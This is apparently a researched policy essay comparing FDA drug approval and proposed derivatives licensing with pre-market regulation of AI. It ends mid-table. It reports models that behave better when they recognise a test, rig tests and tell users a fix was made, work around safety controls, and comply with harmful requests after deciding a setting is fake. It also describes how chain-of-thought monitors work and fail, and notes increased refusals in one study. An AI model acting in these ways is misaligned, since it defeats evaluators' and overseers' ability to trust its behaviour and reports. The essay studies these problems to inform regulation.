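The evidence the 1962 law required comes mostly from randomised trials. Suppose 2,000 people are at risk of a heart attack. Researchers randomly assign 1,000 of them to take a new drug and the other 1,000 to take a dummy pill. Over the next year, 100 people in the dummy-pill group have a heart attack, compared with 70 in the drug group.

If doctors had chosen who got the drug, they might have given it to healthier patients, who would have done better anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, diet, severity of illness and everything else, including factors nobody has thought of. In a well-run trial, only the drug or chance can explain the gap in outcomes.

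The size of the chance variation is easy to estimate. The rates are 10% and 7%, a difference of 3 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would typically vary from one trial to the next, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0125,

or about 1.25 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 3 gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 5.4 points. Intervals calculated in this way contain the true difference in about 95% of trials. If the drug did nothing, a gap of at least 30 heart attacks in either direction would appear in fewer than 2% of trials.

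The calculation uses only the number of people and the number of heart attacks. It would be the same whether the drug thinned the blood, lowered blood pressure or did something no one had discovered. This has allowed the FDA to approve drugs whose mechanism is unknown. It approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about why it works. In 1999 it approved levetiracetam for epilepsy, and the manufacturer describes the drug's precise mechanism as unknown on the label. Doctors had used aspirin for about 70 years before the British pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation.

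Reviewers know a good deal about a drug even when nobody can explain how it works. They see its chemical formula, the animal studies and the data on how the body absorbs and removes it. The formula is particularly useful because inspectors can use it to check that the pills in a pharmacy are the same as the ones in the trial.

Trials are much worse at finding rare harms. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular serious reaction. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the trial can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 serious reactions. A trial of this size would have about a 74% chance of missing a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 people.

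A harm that resembles a common illness can escape notice even when it occurs in the trial. If a drug doubled the risk of a heart attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the expected number of heart attacks in a trial with 1,500 people in each group would be one or two without the drug and three with it. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Companies and regulators can find such harms only after the drug is on sale, when far more people are taking it, and only if they look for them.

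### Who would pay for the evidence?

Kapczynski, who teaches law at Yale, argues that the FDA's main job is to make companies produce and share information about their drugs. People more often describe the agency as protecting patients from danger or certifying quality for buyers who can't judge it themselves. But the evidence a certifier needs doesn't exist until somebody pays for a trial, which can cost many millions of dollars.

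Without regulation, companies have more reason to pay for evidence that a drug works than for evidence that it is dangerous. A company with a patent profits from discovering that its drug works, since nobody else may sell it, but loses money if it discovers that the drug is dangerous. A rival could pay for a trial that exposed the danger, but every other rival would share the benefit. The market therefore produces too little evidence, especially unfavorable evidence. The FDA corrects this by barring a company from marketing a drug until it has submitted the evidence.

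Her account explains why, once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for any other, but the company may promote it only for the approved one. If the aim were simply to protect patients, the agency would restrict prescriptions too. The rule makes more sense as an incentive, because a company that wants to advertise a new use must first run a trial, which an individual doctor is in no position to do.

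The drugs from before 1962 offer some support for her argument. Mintz reported that when the Academy's panels asked for proof, the makers of a significant proportion of these drugs could not back up at least one of their claims with substantial evidence. Randomised trials were already an established method, since British researchers had published one of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948. Companies had been free to run controlled trials for years, but approval law gave them a strong reason to do so.

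Companies also hid results they did have. Kapczynski describes a comparison of the FDA's files on antidepressants with the published literature. The agency considered 38 of the 74 trials in its files (51%) to be positive. Journals had published only 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) looked positive. A doctor who had read every published trial would have greatly overestimated how often the drugs worked.

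Outsiders without legal powers struggle to correct this. The Cochrane group, a respected network that reviews medical evidence, published a largely favourable review of the influenza drug Tamiflu. When an outside researcher raised doubts about some unpublished trials, Roche, the manufacturer, refused to hand over the data. The reviewers needed four years and a public campaign by a medical journal to get it, and they reversed their conclusion after reading it. The FDA can demand such data from a company that wants approval, but it needs enough staff to read it, since a single application can run to more than 400,000 pages. Between 1954 and 1977 the agency grew from fewer than 1,000 employees to 7,300.

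*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, an American policy research organisation, applies to AI Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. It suggests that the opacity of AI systems is also partly the result of weak incentives. The argument is persuasive, but "how drugs worked" overstates what companies had to learn. To win approval, they had to find out whether their drugs worked, for whom, and with what side effects. They did not have to discover the mechanism, as lithium shows, although some did so for their own reasons.

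Approval also doesn't guarantee that companies ask the right questions. Merck's own scientists worried early on that its painkiller Vioxx might harm the heart, but none of the studies it ran to win approval was designed to measure that risk. Merck sold Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, and nearly 30,000 people eventually brought claims against the company over heart problems. Approval law failed these patients at first, but it later produced the evidence that ended the sales. That evidence emerged only because Merck had to run new trials to get Vioxx approved for another use, and the people monitoring safety in those trials pushed the company to examine heart problems.

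Companies also have less reason to finish their research once they can sell a drug. Kapczynski cites a study of 22 drugs that the FDA approved quickly between 2009 and 2013 on condition that their makers ran further studies. Companies completed only half of those studies within three years. AI Now similarly finds that the FDA's power drops sharply after a product reaches the market.

Even the completed trials may measure the wrong thing. To save time, companies often measure a substitute, such as cholesterol instead of deaths from heart disease. In a review of 20 years of heart trials, researchers had followed up fewer than a third of the favourable results on substitute measures to see whether patients benefited. About half of those follow-ups did not find the benefit. Companies will produce whatever evidence the regulator accepts, so the value of the rule depends on what the regulator accepts.

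### What did patients lose by waiting?

Requiring proof can keep useful drugs off the market, because proof takes time and money. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of this effect. Companies had introduced about 40 new drug compounds a year in the United States in the decade before the 1962 amendments, and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new products to estimate that companies would have introduced roughly 40 a year without the amendments, so he blamed the amendments for nearly all of the decline.

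He also looked for a benefit from the law. He reasoned that if the old rules had let in many useless drugs, doctors would have tried them and stopped prescribing them, so drugs introduced after 1962 should have held their sales better than earlier ones. He found little difference. He concluded that the law had cost patients far more than it saved them, and compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10% on prescription drugs.

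This test of usefulness relies on doctors being able to see which drugs failed. The DESI results give good reason to doubt this, since doctors had prescribed many of the drugs with unsupported claims for years. A patient who recovers after taking a useless antibiotic mixture looks the same as a patient the mixture cured. The count of new drugs has a related weakness, because a missing drug is a loss only if it would have worked.

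The number of new drugs had also started to fall before 1962, and it fell in countries without the American law. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the stricter rules, those rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and other causes tripled it. One possible cause is that researchers had already made the easier discoveries. This estimate is more believable than Peltzman's, though it still implies that the rules made new drugs much more expensive to develop.

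Regulation also made some American patients wait for drugs that patients elsewhere already had. British doctors were using propranolol for angina, a form of chest pain, in the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve it for that purpose until 1973, so American patients lost years of treatment. Critics called such delays the "drug lag". They also complained about the absence of practolol, a similar heart drug that went on sale in Britain in 1970. British doctors then found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker had withdrawn it from general use by 1976. The delay had protected American patients from a harm that nobody knew about when the critics were complaining.

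The FDA's incentives favour caution. The law professor Omarova points out in *License to Deal* that the approval of an unsafe drug is highly visible and can permanently damage the agency's reputation. But it is hard to identify the people who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. Since the 1980s, patients with serious diseases have made the harm caused by delay more visible, often with help from drug companies. The FDA already lets very sick people apply to use unapproved drugs and grants 99% of the requests, but Kapczynski notes that the companies often refuse to supply the drugs.

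In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. The AI Now Institute worries that this arrangement gives the companies leverage over the agency. Kapczynski cites two studies in which drugs that went through faster reviews had more safety problems once they were on sale. She adds that nobody has a good measure of the total harm or the total benefit of faster approval. So the debate that Peltzman began is still open, though hardly anyone with influence proposes returning to the rules of 1961. It is now mostly about how much evidence the FDA should require and how quickly.

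### A drug-style licence for financial products

After the financial crisis, several academics proposed regulating financial products like drugs. Omarova's 2012 proposal covered the complex derivatives and mortgage securities that banks sell mainly to one another and to large investors. A bank would need a licence for each new product and would have to make the case for that product.

Omarova (2013), in *From Reaction to Prevention*, describes three tests. First, the bank would have to identify who would use the product and show that it met a real business need that existing products did not, and that this need significantly outweighed the product's likely use for speculation. The bank would also have to show, second, that it could manage the risks and, third, that the product did not threaten the financial system as a whole. The Dodd-Frank Act made trades visible after firms had agreed to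 them, but Omarova objected that it still let firms decide which risks entered the market.

There was an American precedent. From 1974 to 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval to list any new futures contract. The House had wanted an explicit test of economic purpose. The industry objected that nobody could predict how traders would use a new contract, and the Senate substituted a vaguer test of the public interest. The CFTC interpreted that test to include economic purpose. An exchange had to show that businesses could reasonably be expected to use the contract regularly, either to protect themselves against price changes or to set prices. Omarova admits that it is hard to tell how strictly the agency applied this requirement.

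The system broke down because it covered only part of the market. Banks could sell private swaps without this approval, and foreign exchanges had begun to compete for American customers. The American exchanges complained that waiting for approval put them at a disadvantage. In 1997 the CFTC introduced a ten-day procedure for some contracts, and in 1999 it let exchanges list new contracts without prior approval. Congress then repealed the requirement in 2000, in the same Act that freed most private derivatives from oversight. Drug companies could not make a similar complaint, at least once DESI had dealt with the old drugs, because their competitors could not legally sell unapproved drugs either.

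Omarova's plan came two years after Congress passed Dodd-Frank, too late to influence the main reform. In 2009, before Dodd-Frank passed, members of both houses introduced bills to create a commission on the safety of consumer financial products, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed giving such a body the power to approve products in advance, as the FDA does. After a long political struggle, Congress created a consumer protection bureau without explicitly giving it that power.

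Omarova gives several reasons why her licensing proposal would be difficult to adopt. Regulators would struggle to define a separate product, because a bank can change one term of a contract and call it new. If the definition is too broad, the regulator will receive more applications than it can handle, and if it is too narrow, banks can avoid licensing. Banks would also argue that licensing stifles innovation and drives business abroad. She also thinks the purpose of drug law is much easier to defend, because few politicians will openly oppose protecting lives, but many will defend speculation as part of a healthy market.

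The lack of anything like a clinical trial seems the most serious of these difficulties. One patient's reaction to a drug usually has no effect on another's, so results from 2,000 people are a good guide to how the next million will react. The danger of a derivative often depends on how many firms hold it and whether they would all have to sell at once, which a small trial would not reveal. Many of the riskiest contracts are also made for a single client, so it may be impossible to test the same contract repeatedly. Omarova accepts that experiments are generally not feasible in finance and that mathematical models are not reliable enough to replace them. A financial regulator would therefore have to judge most applications by argument, against banks with more money and more experts.

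She presented the plan as a thought experiment and doubted that politicians had the will to adopt it. She thought it might take another major crisis to change that.

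## Where do the comparisons with drugs and derivatives break down?

Omarova's licensing plan for derivatives had no equivalent of a clinical trial to rely on. AI developers, by contrast, can test a model in thousands of simulated conversations before releasing it. But a drug trial is informative only because the pill in the pharmacy is the same as the pill in the trial and acts the same way in both places, and neither condition is certain to hold for an AI model.

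### What would a regulator be approving?

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who had suggested drug-style approval for consumer finance, later considered it for frontier AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that the FDA's system depends on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. A drug is a particular molecule, so it is clear what the agency approved. The number of companies developing drugs is manageable. Experts know most of the ways a drug can cause harm, such as by damaging the liver, and can estimate how often it will. And it is hard for a company to test or sell a new drug in secret, because hospitals and insurers would notice.

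A customer can change an AI model after it leaves its developer, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) or by connecting it to software that lets it send emails and run programs. Either change can alter the risks, so the regulator would have to decide when an altered product needs a fresh approval, which is the problem Omarova saw with bank contracts.

These changes also make it harder to learn from experience. Researchers can pool the records of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but they may learn little about one bank's modified model from an accident with another's. Carpenter and Ezell add that the customer who makes a risky change often knows less about the model than its developer and can't test it as thoroughly.

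Developers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, then introduced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.1 was the newest version for only ten weeks. The panels that reviewed America's old drugs could take three years because the drugs stayed the same in the meantime.

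Those panels also had a list of claims to judge, about five for each product, but a general-purpose model has no such list. A regulator could approve a model for some uses and not others, as the FDA does with drugs, but in medicine a doctor decides whether a patient should get the drug. Nobody does this for chatbot users, and the same model that summarises a nurse's notes can also write fraudulent emails.

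If a drug turns out to be dangerous, its maker can stop producing it, and the remaining pills eventually run out or expire. Downloaded model weights remain usable after the developer stops distributing them. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model's weights and use them. They therefore ask whether a regulator would have to approve some large training runs in advance, though the FDA doesn't need to approve a chemist's making a new molecule. That question is more pressing because the research models that broke out of their developers' testing environments did damage before anyone had applied to sell them.

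### Harms without probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can list what might happen but can't say how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may involve both Knight's uncertainty and something worse, because nobody can list all the harms. Even in a drug trial, researchers can measure only the reactions that somebody notices.

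Testers usually look for unknown harms in AI by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, but they mostly try what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that American financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. People tend to assume that the worst thing on record is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of choosing the strictest possible rule whenever someone can describe a catastrophe.

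This objection is strong for catastrophes but much weaker for everyday harms such as wrong diagnoses, which a regulator can count the way it counts a drug's side effects.

AI harms can also spread, so derivatives are a better comparison here than drugs. One patient's bad reaction to a drug doesn't harm the next patient, but every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a trick that works against one company's assistant may work against thousands of others on the same day. A model released in a country with weak rules can also cause harm in a country with strict ones. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that countries need common rules for AI far more than they do for drugs. They find some encouragement in the history of drug law, where Europe tightened its standards towards America's without a race to the bottom, although that took decades.

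### When the product recognises the test

An AI system may react to being tested, which a pill cannot do. In drug trials, it is the patients who can tell they are being studied, which is one reason researchers give one group a dummy pill and don't reveal who got which.

A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from mentioning it and from acting on it. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it or acting on it. Frontier models do much better than chance when researchers ask them to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use.

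Developers report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they typically have a second model read the new model's chain of thought and count how often it speculates that it is being tested. This method takes few resources, but it misses every case in which a model recognises a test without writing that down.

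Anthropic has therefore also begun to examine its models' internal activity. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, an investigating model read transcripts and used a tool that translates Mythos 5.1's internal activity into English. In one scenario, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it, and it handled the user well. The conversation never mentioned a test, but the tool described the model's internal state with phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". Such descriptions can be wrong, so a regulator would also have to decide how far to trust them.

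The newest rates are for Mythos 5.2, released in November, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes them from its system card. A judging model scored each transcript of Anthropic's behavioural audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links awareness of a test to something the audited model chose to do.

| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
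|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The audit is full of strange and extreme situations, so these rates probably overstate how often a model would recognize an ordinary-looking test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, gives a figure of about 29% for that model. The audit's rates can't be compared with that figure because it counts any private suspicion of a test, whether or not the model acted on it.

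A rate of 43% doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse because of what it recognised, or by how much. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reports almost nothing about this. An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. peralice gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between two versions released ten weeks apart. Four days before publishing these results, peralice had published a post about models' lack of situational awareness.

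Larger studies disagree about the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that inserting thoughts about being tested into the reasoning of openly available models made little difference to their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such thoughts made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Schoen and colleagues found that such thoughts made models less likely to take covert actions. In another study, models trained on documents describing how safety tests work scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so a regulator can't apply a standard correction.

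### What this does to pre-market testing

Adding patients to a drug trial brings its estimate closer to the truth, but adding tests may not do the same for an AI model that can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. It will then cheat in 0.2% of tests. A thousand tests will turn up about two cases and a million about 2,000, so the larger sample gives a more precise estimate that is still ten times too low.

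A regulator may not be able to tell which tests a model recognised, and if it discarded those tests, the rest would not be a fair sample. One of the studies in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that models were more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability, so the regulator might have to discard the tests it cares about most.

A regulator might also make the opposite error and dismiss a failure as a reaction to an unconvincing test. In some transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1, the internal evidence suggested that the model had concluded that its surroundings were fake and then complied with a harmful request. Dismissing such a failure would be unwise because a model could also mistake a real hospital or bank for a fake one. Anthropic now scores its models on whether they do serious harm after deciding that a situation isn't real.

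Products that react to tests existed before AI. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during laboratory tests. Researchers had uncovered the problem by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, so regulators had someone to punish and the company could remove the code. An AI model, however, can learn about tests from its training data without anyone intending it.

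Road testing is still a good guide to what regulators could do. They could treat good results before release as weaker evidence than good results in a drug trial, and rely more on records of how people use the model after release. They could also require developers to run the same tasks with and without signs that the model is being tested and report the difference, which is close to what cheema wants from Anthropic. If a model behaves the same way in both conditions, regulators have some reason to trust its other results.

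Tests of what a model can do may be less affected than tests of how it chooses to behave. Anthropic checked 800 transcripts from its tests of dangerous biological and cyber skills for signs that Mythos 5.1 was deliberately underperforming, and found none that would have changed the results. But the check used only what the model wrote, so it could have missed a model that hid its reasons. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". Developers use these tests to decide whether to release a model, so flaws in the tests affect release decisions even in countries with no approval law.

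### What a regulator can do with a model but not with a patient

In other ways, AI is much easier to study than a drug. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. But a bank's neural network can process the same application twice, once with the applicant's sex changed. If the answer changes, the regulator knows that this entry made the difference for this applicant. (A language model that gives varying answers needs several runs of each version.)

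A test that changes only the entry for a person's sex can miss discrimination, because a network can infer sex from other entries, such as a career break. To find that kind of discrimination, the regulator has to change those entries too or compare the results for whole groups.

A developer can also copy a model and test all the copies at once. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios. The investigating model could rewind a conversation and try something else, which no doctor can do with a patient. To rule out a harm that occurs more than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without a case. A drug company could never recruit that many patients, but running three million short conversations is feasible.

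Someone then has to read the transcripts. In Anthropic's audit, an earlier model, Mythos 5, did most of the questioning and also judged the answers. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 as a judge, it scored bad transcripts slightly higher if it was told that another Claude had produced them, though by only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. Wang's objection about graders who lack the right answers also applies here. Testing can also harm outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

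A company that runs a model on its own servers can record everything the model receives and produces. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety controls or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. A drug trial could easily miss a reaction that rare, and once a drug is on sale, the FDA depends heavily on people to report what went wrong. But complete records contain a lot of private information, and a developer has no logs when people download a model and run it themselves.

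### Checking an algorithm and checking a loan officer

An AI system often replaces a person, and people are hard to inspect too, as Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A loan officer who turns down too many women may deny it or not know it. Nobody can show the officer the same application again with one detail changed and expect a fresh answer.

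Researchers have tried to get around this with invented applicants. Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand sent nearly 5,000 CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically white names received about 50% more replies than those with typically black names. This was strong evidence of discrimination across the job market. But each employer received only a few CVs, so the researchers could not tell which employers had discriminated.

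An investigator can put thousands of questions to a single algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues divide the algorithm into a program that makes the decisions and a program that trained it. Even if nobody can follow the first program's arithmetic, people made the main choices behind the second, and an investigator can examine those choices one at a time. For example, a company might train a hiring program to predict which applicants its managers would rate highly. If the managers are prejudiced, the program's predictions will reflect their prejudice, and the investigator can test this by retraining the program to predict sales instead. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the gap between groups of applicants came from the choice of target.

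All this depends on records that a company might prefer not to keep. The company has to preserve the training data, the goal it set and each version of the program. An investigator needs a legal right to examine these records and test the program on new cases, and also has to know which applicants belong to which group. Without a law that requires these things, a company can delete the evidence, and its algorithm may then be no easier to check than the loan officer.

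The argument works best for decisions like lending and hiring, where the program gives one kind of answer and an investigator can count the results. It is less convincing when a loan officer asks a chatbot for advice and then decides alone, because the regulator has to investigate both the officer and the chatbot. It also gives no assurance about a frontier model that can tell when it is being investigated.

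### The case against approving models in advance

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a response to a White House adviser who had suggested treating AI models like drugs, argues against requiring approval mainly because of the harm from delay. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, while an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months. Delaying one drug harms the patients who need it, but delaying a general-purpose model could hold back medicine, cybersecurity and many other fields at once. The people harmed would be as hard to identify as those who died waiting for heart drugs.

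Comparing years with months is somewhat misleading, because the 10 to 15 years include discovering the drug and running the trials. AI tests don't have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, so a review could be far shorter. Short delays also don't accumulate, so if a regulator held every new version for four weeks, people would always be four weeks behind, however often developers replaced their models. But at Anthropic's recent pace, a one-year review would leave people four or five versions behind, and the regulator would mostly be approving models that their makers had already abandoned.

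Delay can also make people less safe. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less overall than Mythos 5, so holding it back would have left users with the worse-behaved model for longer. But Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A reviewer would have had to decide which of these mattered more, and there is no agreed way to do that. The essay's questions about what "proven safe" means and who defines it raise the same problem.

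It also argues that approval would favour big companies, which can afford lawyers and long waits, over start-ups and university laboratories. Carpenter and Ezell accept that approval is easier to run in an industry with a few large firms. The concentration that helps the regulator may therefore reduce competition, and it could deepen the dependence on a few suppliers that slowed the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The essay's last objection is that models produce speech, so requiring permission to release one might violate the American constitution's protection against censorship in advance.

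The essay proposes voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to specific threats. This would avoid most of the delay, but the regulator could not require evidence, and the history of drugs suggests that companies produce much less of it when nobody can block their sales. The Cato Institute suggests a compromise in which private, specialised bodies test models for particular dangers, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, under the supervision of the relevant federal agency. Only a public authority could block a release, and it would have to meet fixed deadlines. Cato admits that arrangements like this tend to drift towards government control. American stock exchanges at first largely regulated themselves, but over the decades Congress and the SEC took over more and more of the decisions.

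*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft of Carpenter's work with Ezell, suggested that governments may find AI rules easier to reverse than rules elsewhere, which would make trying approval regulation less risky. Delay seems manageable if reviews are short and cover only the most dangerous abilities. The lack of a convincing test is harder to fix. Carpenter and Ezell consider it perhaps the greatest obstacle, since a regulator that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one would impose the delay without the protection. They don't think it is permanent, and point out that drug approval took most of a century to develop.

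### Drugs, derivatives and AI on the four regulatory tasks

| Task | Drugs | Over-the-counter derivatives | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a harm | Trials reveal common effects, but rare ones often appear only after sale | Trade reports show large positions, but regulators had few reports before 2010 | Logs and repeated tests reveal frequent harms, but a model may behave differently in a test |
| Trace it to a cause | A trial can show that the drug caused the harm without explaining how | Contracts show who owes what, but bad loans can stay hidden inside complex products | Rerunning a case shows which input mattered, but often not why |
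| Compel a change | The FDA can refuse or withdraw approval, and doctors can often prescribe something else | Congress restored the legal power in 2010, but too much depends on the market to ban it | A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but not copies that people have downloaded, and users may depend on it |
| Verify the change | Inspectors can check the formula, and a new trial can check the effect | Clearing-house records show whether firms have provided collateral | Testers can repeat the same cases, provided they have the version in use and it behaves the same way outside the test |

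## Are AI systems in fact becoming harder to read?

The claim that governments lose leverage over AI assumes that the systems are getting harder to understand. In one important way, leading models first became easier to understand, because in 2024 they began to write out much of their reasoning before answering. This gave overseers something to read that earlier models had not produced, but in 2026 the written reasoning started to reveal less.

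### How written reasoning made models easier to read

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out per token. If a problem takes more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people do with long division.

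Users of earlier chatbots could get some of this by asking for an answer "step by step". But developers had trained those chatbots to make everything they wrote look helpful and harmless, so the steps were written partly to look good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains why the newer models' reasoning is more revealing. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good answer. If developers grade only the answer, training favours reasoning that helps to reach a good one and doesn't directly penalise a model for writing down an improper plan.

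In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind that summary, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one attempt, the model discussed tricking the tests in its reasoning and described a method as "arguably cheating". In another, the model rigged the tests, told the user that it had made the fix, and left no sign of the deception in its reasoning. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer would have given an overseer much more evidence of cheating in the first case, but no more in the second.

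Guan and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can be useful without being a complete record of the computation. An overseer needs only enough information to tell whether the model is misbehaving, and a partial record may provide that.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They described a new and fragile opportunity to monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning. They accepted that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions might affect this kind of monitoring.

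There were several reasons to expect AI systems to become harder to read. Written reasoning costs money, so developers have an incentive to shorten it. Larger models can do more work before they have to write anything down. Rewarding a model for pleasant answers can make its written reasoning less revealing, even if nobody grades that reasoning. Developers might also switch to designs that do most of their thinking without words.

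### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's method, published in December 2025, consists of 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In each, a second AI model, the monitor, reads some of the tested model's output and answers a question about what that model did. The right answer is hard to know, so Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test to get it.

Some tests change one thing and look for its effect. For example, the model diagnoses a patient with and without seeing the patient's own guess. If the guess changes the diagnosis, the monitor should find signs of its influence in the reasoning. Other tests use mathematics or physics problems that experts believe can be solved in only a few ways. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor should detect that. The remaining tests look for a fact about the result. For example, if the model's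 program passes the tests for one of the impossible programming tasks, the model must have cheated.

The score is the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone). A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Tossing a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging everything would score zero.

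Simple accuracy would be misleading here because some models cheat more often than others. If a model cheats once in 100 attempts, a useless monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but it scores zero under OpenAI's method.

The tests that change one thing need a further adjustment, which makes them rather lenient. Suppose a model answers a four-choice question, and the researchers add a hint pointing to one choice. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks that choice 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted choice 85% of the time. The hint therefore caused 80 of every 85 such answers, or 94%. But the researchers can see only that the rate rose by 60 points, so they can be sure of only 60 in 85, or 71%. A monitor that flags 71% of these answers gets a perfect score, even though it has missed many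 that the hint caused.

With these tests, OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and that longer reasoning generally made them easier. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Monitoring worked less well on some tests, such as one that checks whether a model's reasoning shows that it is siding with the user to please them. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have made OpenAI's own models look easier to monitor relative to others.

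Further training did not seem to reduce monitorability much. Guan and colleagues tracked it through two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. It rose early in both and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one. It tended to rise and fall with the length of the reasoning. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI warned that much more training might have a different effect.

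### What changed in 2026

As of March 2026, AI models were still poor at controlling their own reasoning. OpenAI tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. No model obeyed more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest rate was 0.1%. These results are reassuring because researchers worry that a model with this ability, called controllability, might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

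OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is substantially less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes less before it acts, sometimes almost nothing, so the monitor often has too little evidence. Much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length.

The length of Astra's reasoning did not fully explain why it was harder to monitor than Sol. In the test that included the patient's own guess, the guess shifted Astra's diagnoses, but Astra's reasoning gave medical grounds that appeared unrelated to it, and longer reasoning did not fix this. Astra also remained harder to monitor than Sol in a test of destructive actions.

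The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra too, and OpenAI published the results in the same document. The institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems to answer without any written reasoning, and measured each problem's difficulty by how long a person takes to solve it. The last row below shows how long a person takes on problems that each model could solve 50% of the time.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
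|---|---|---|---|
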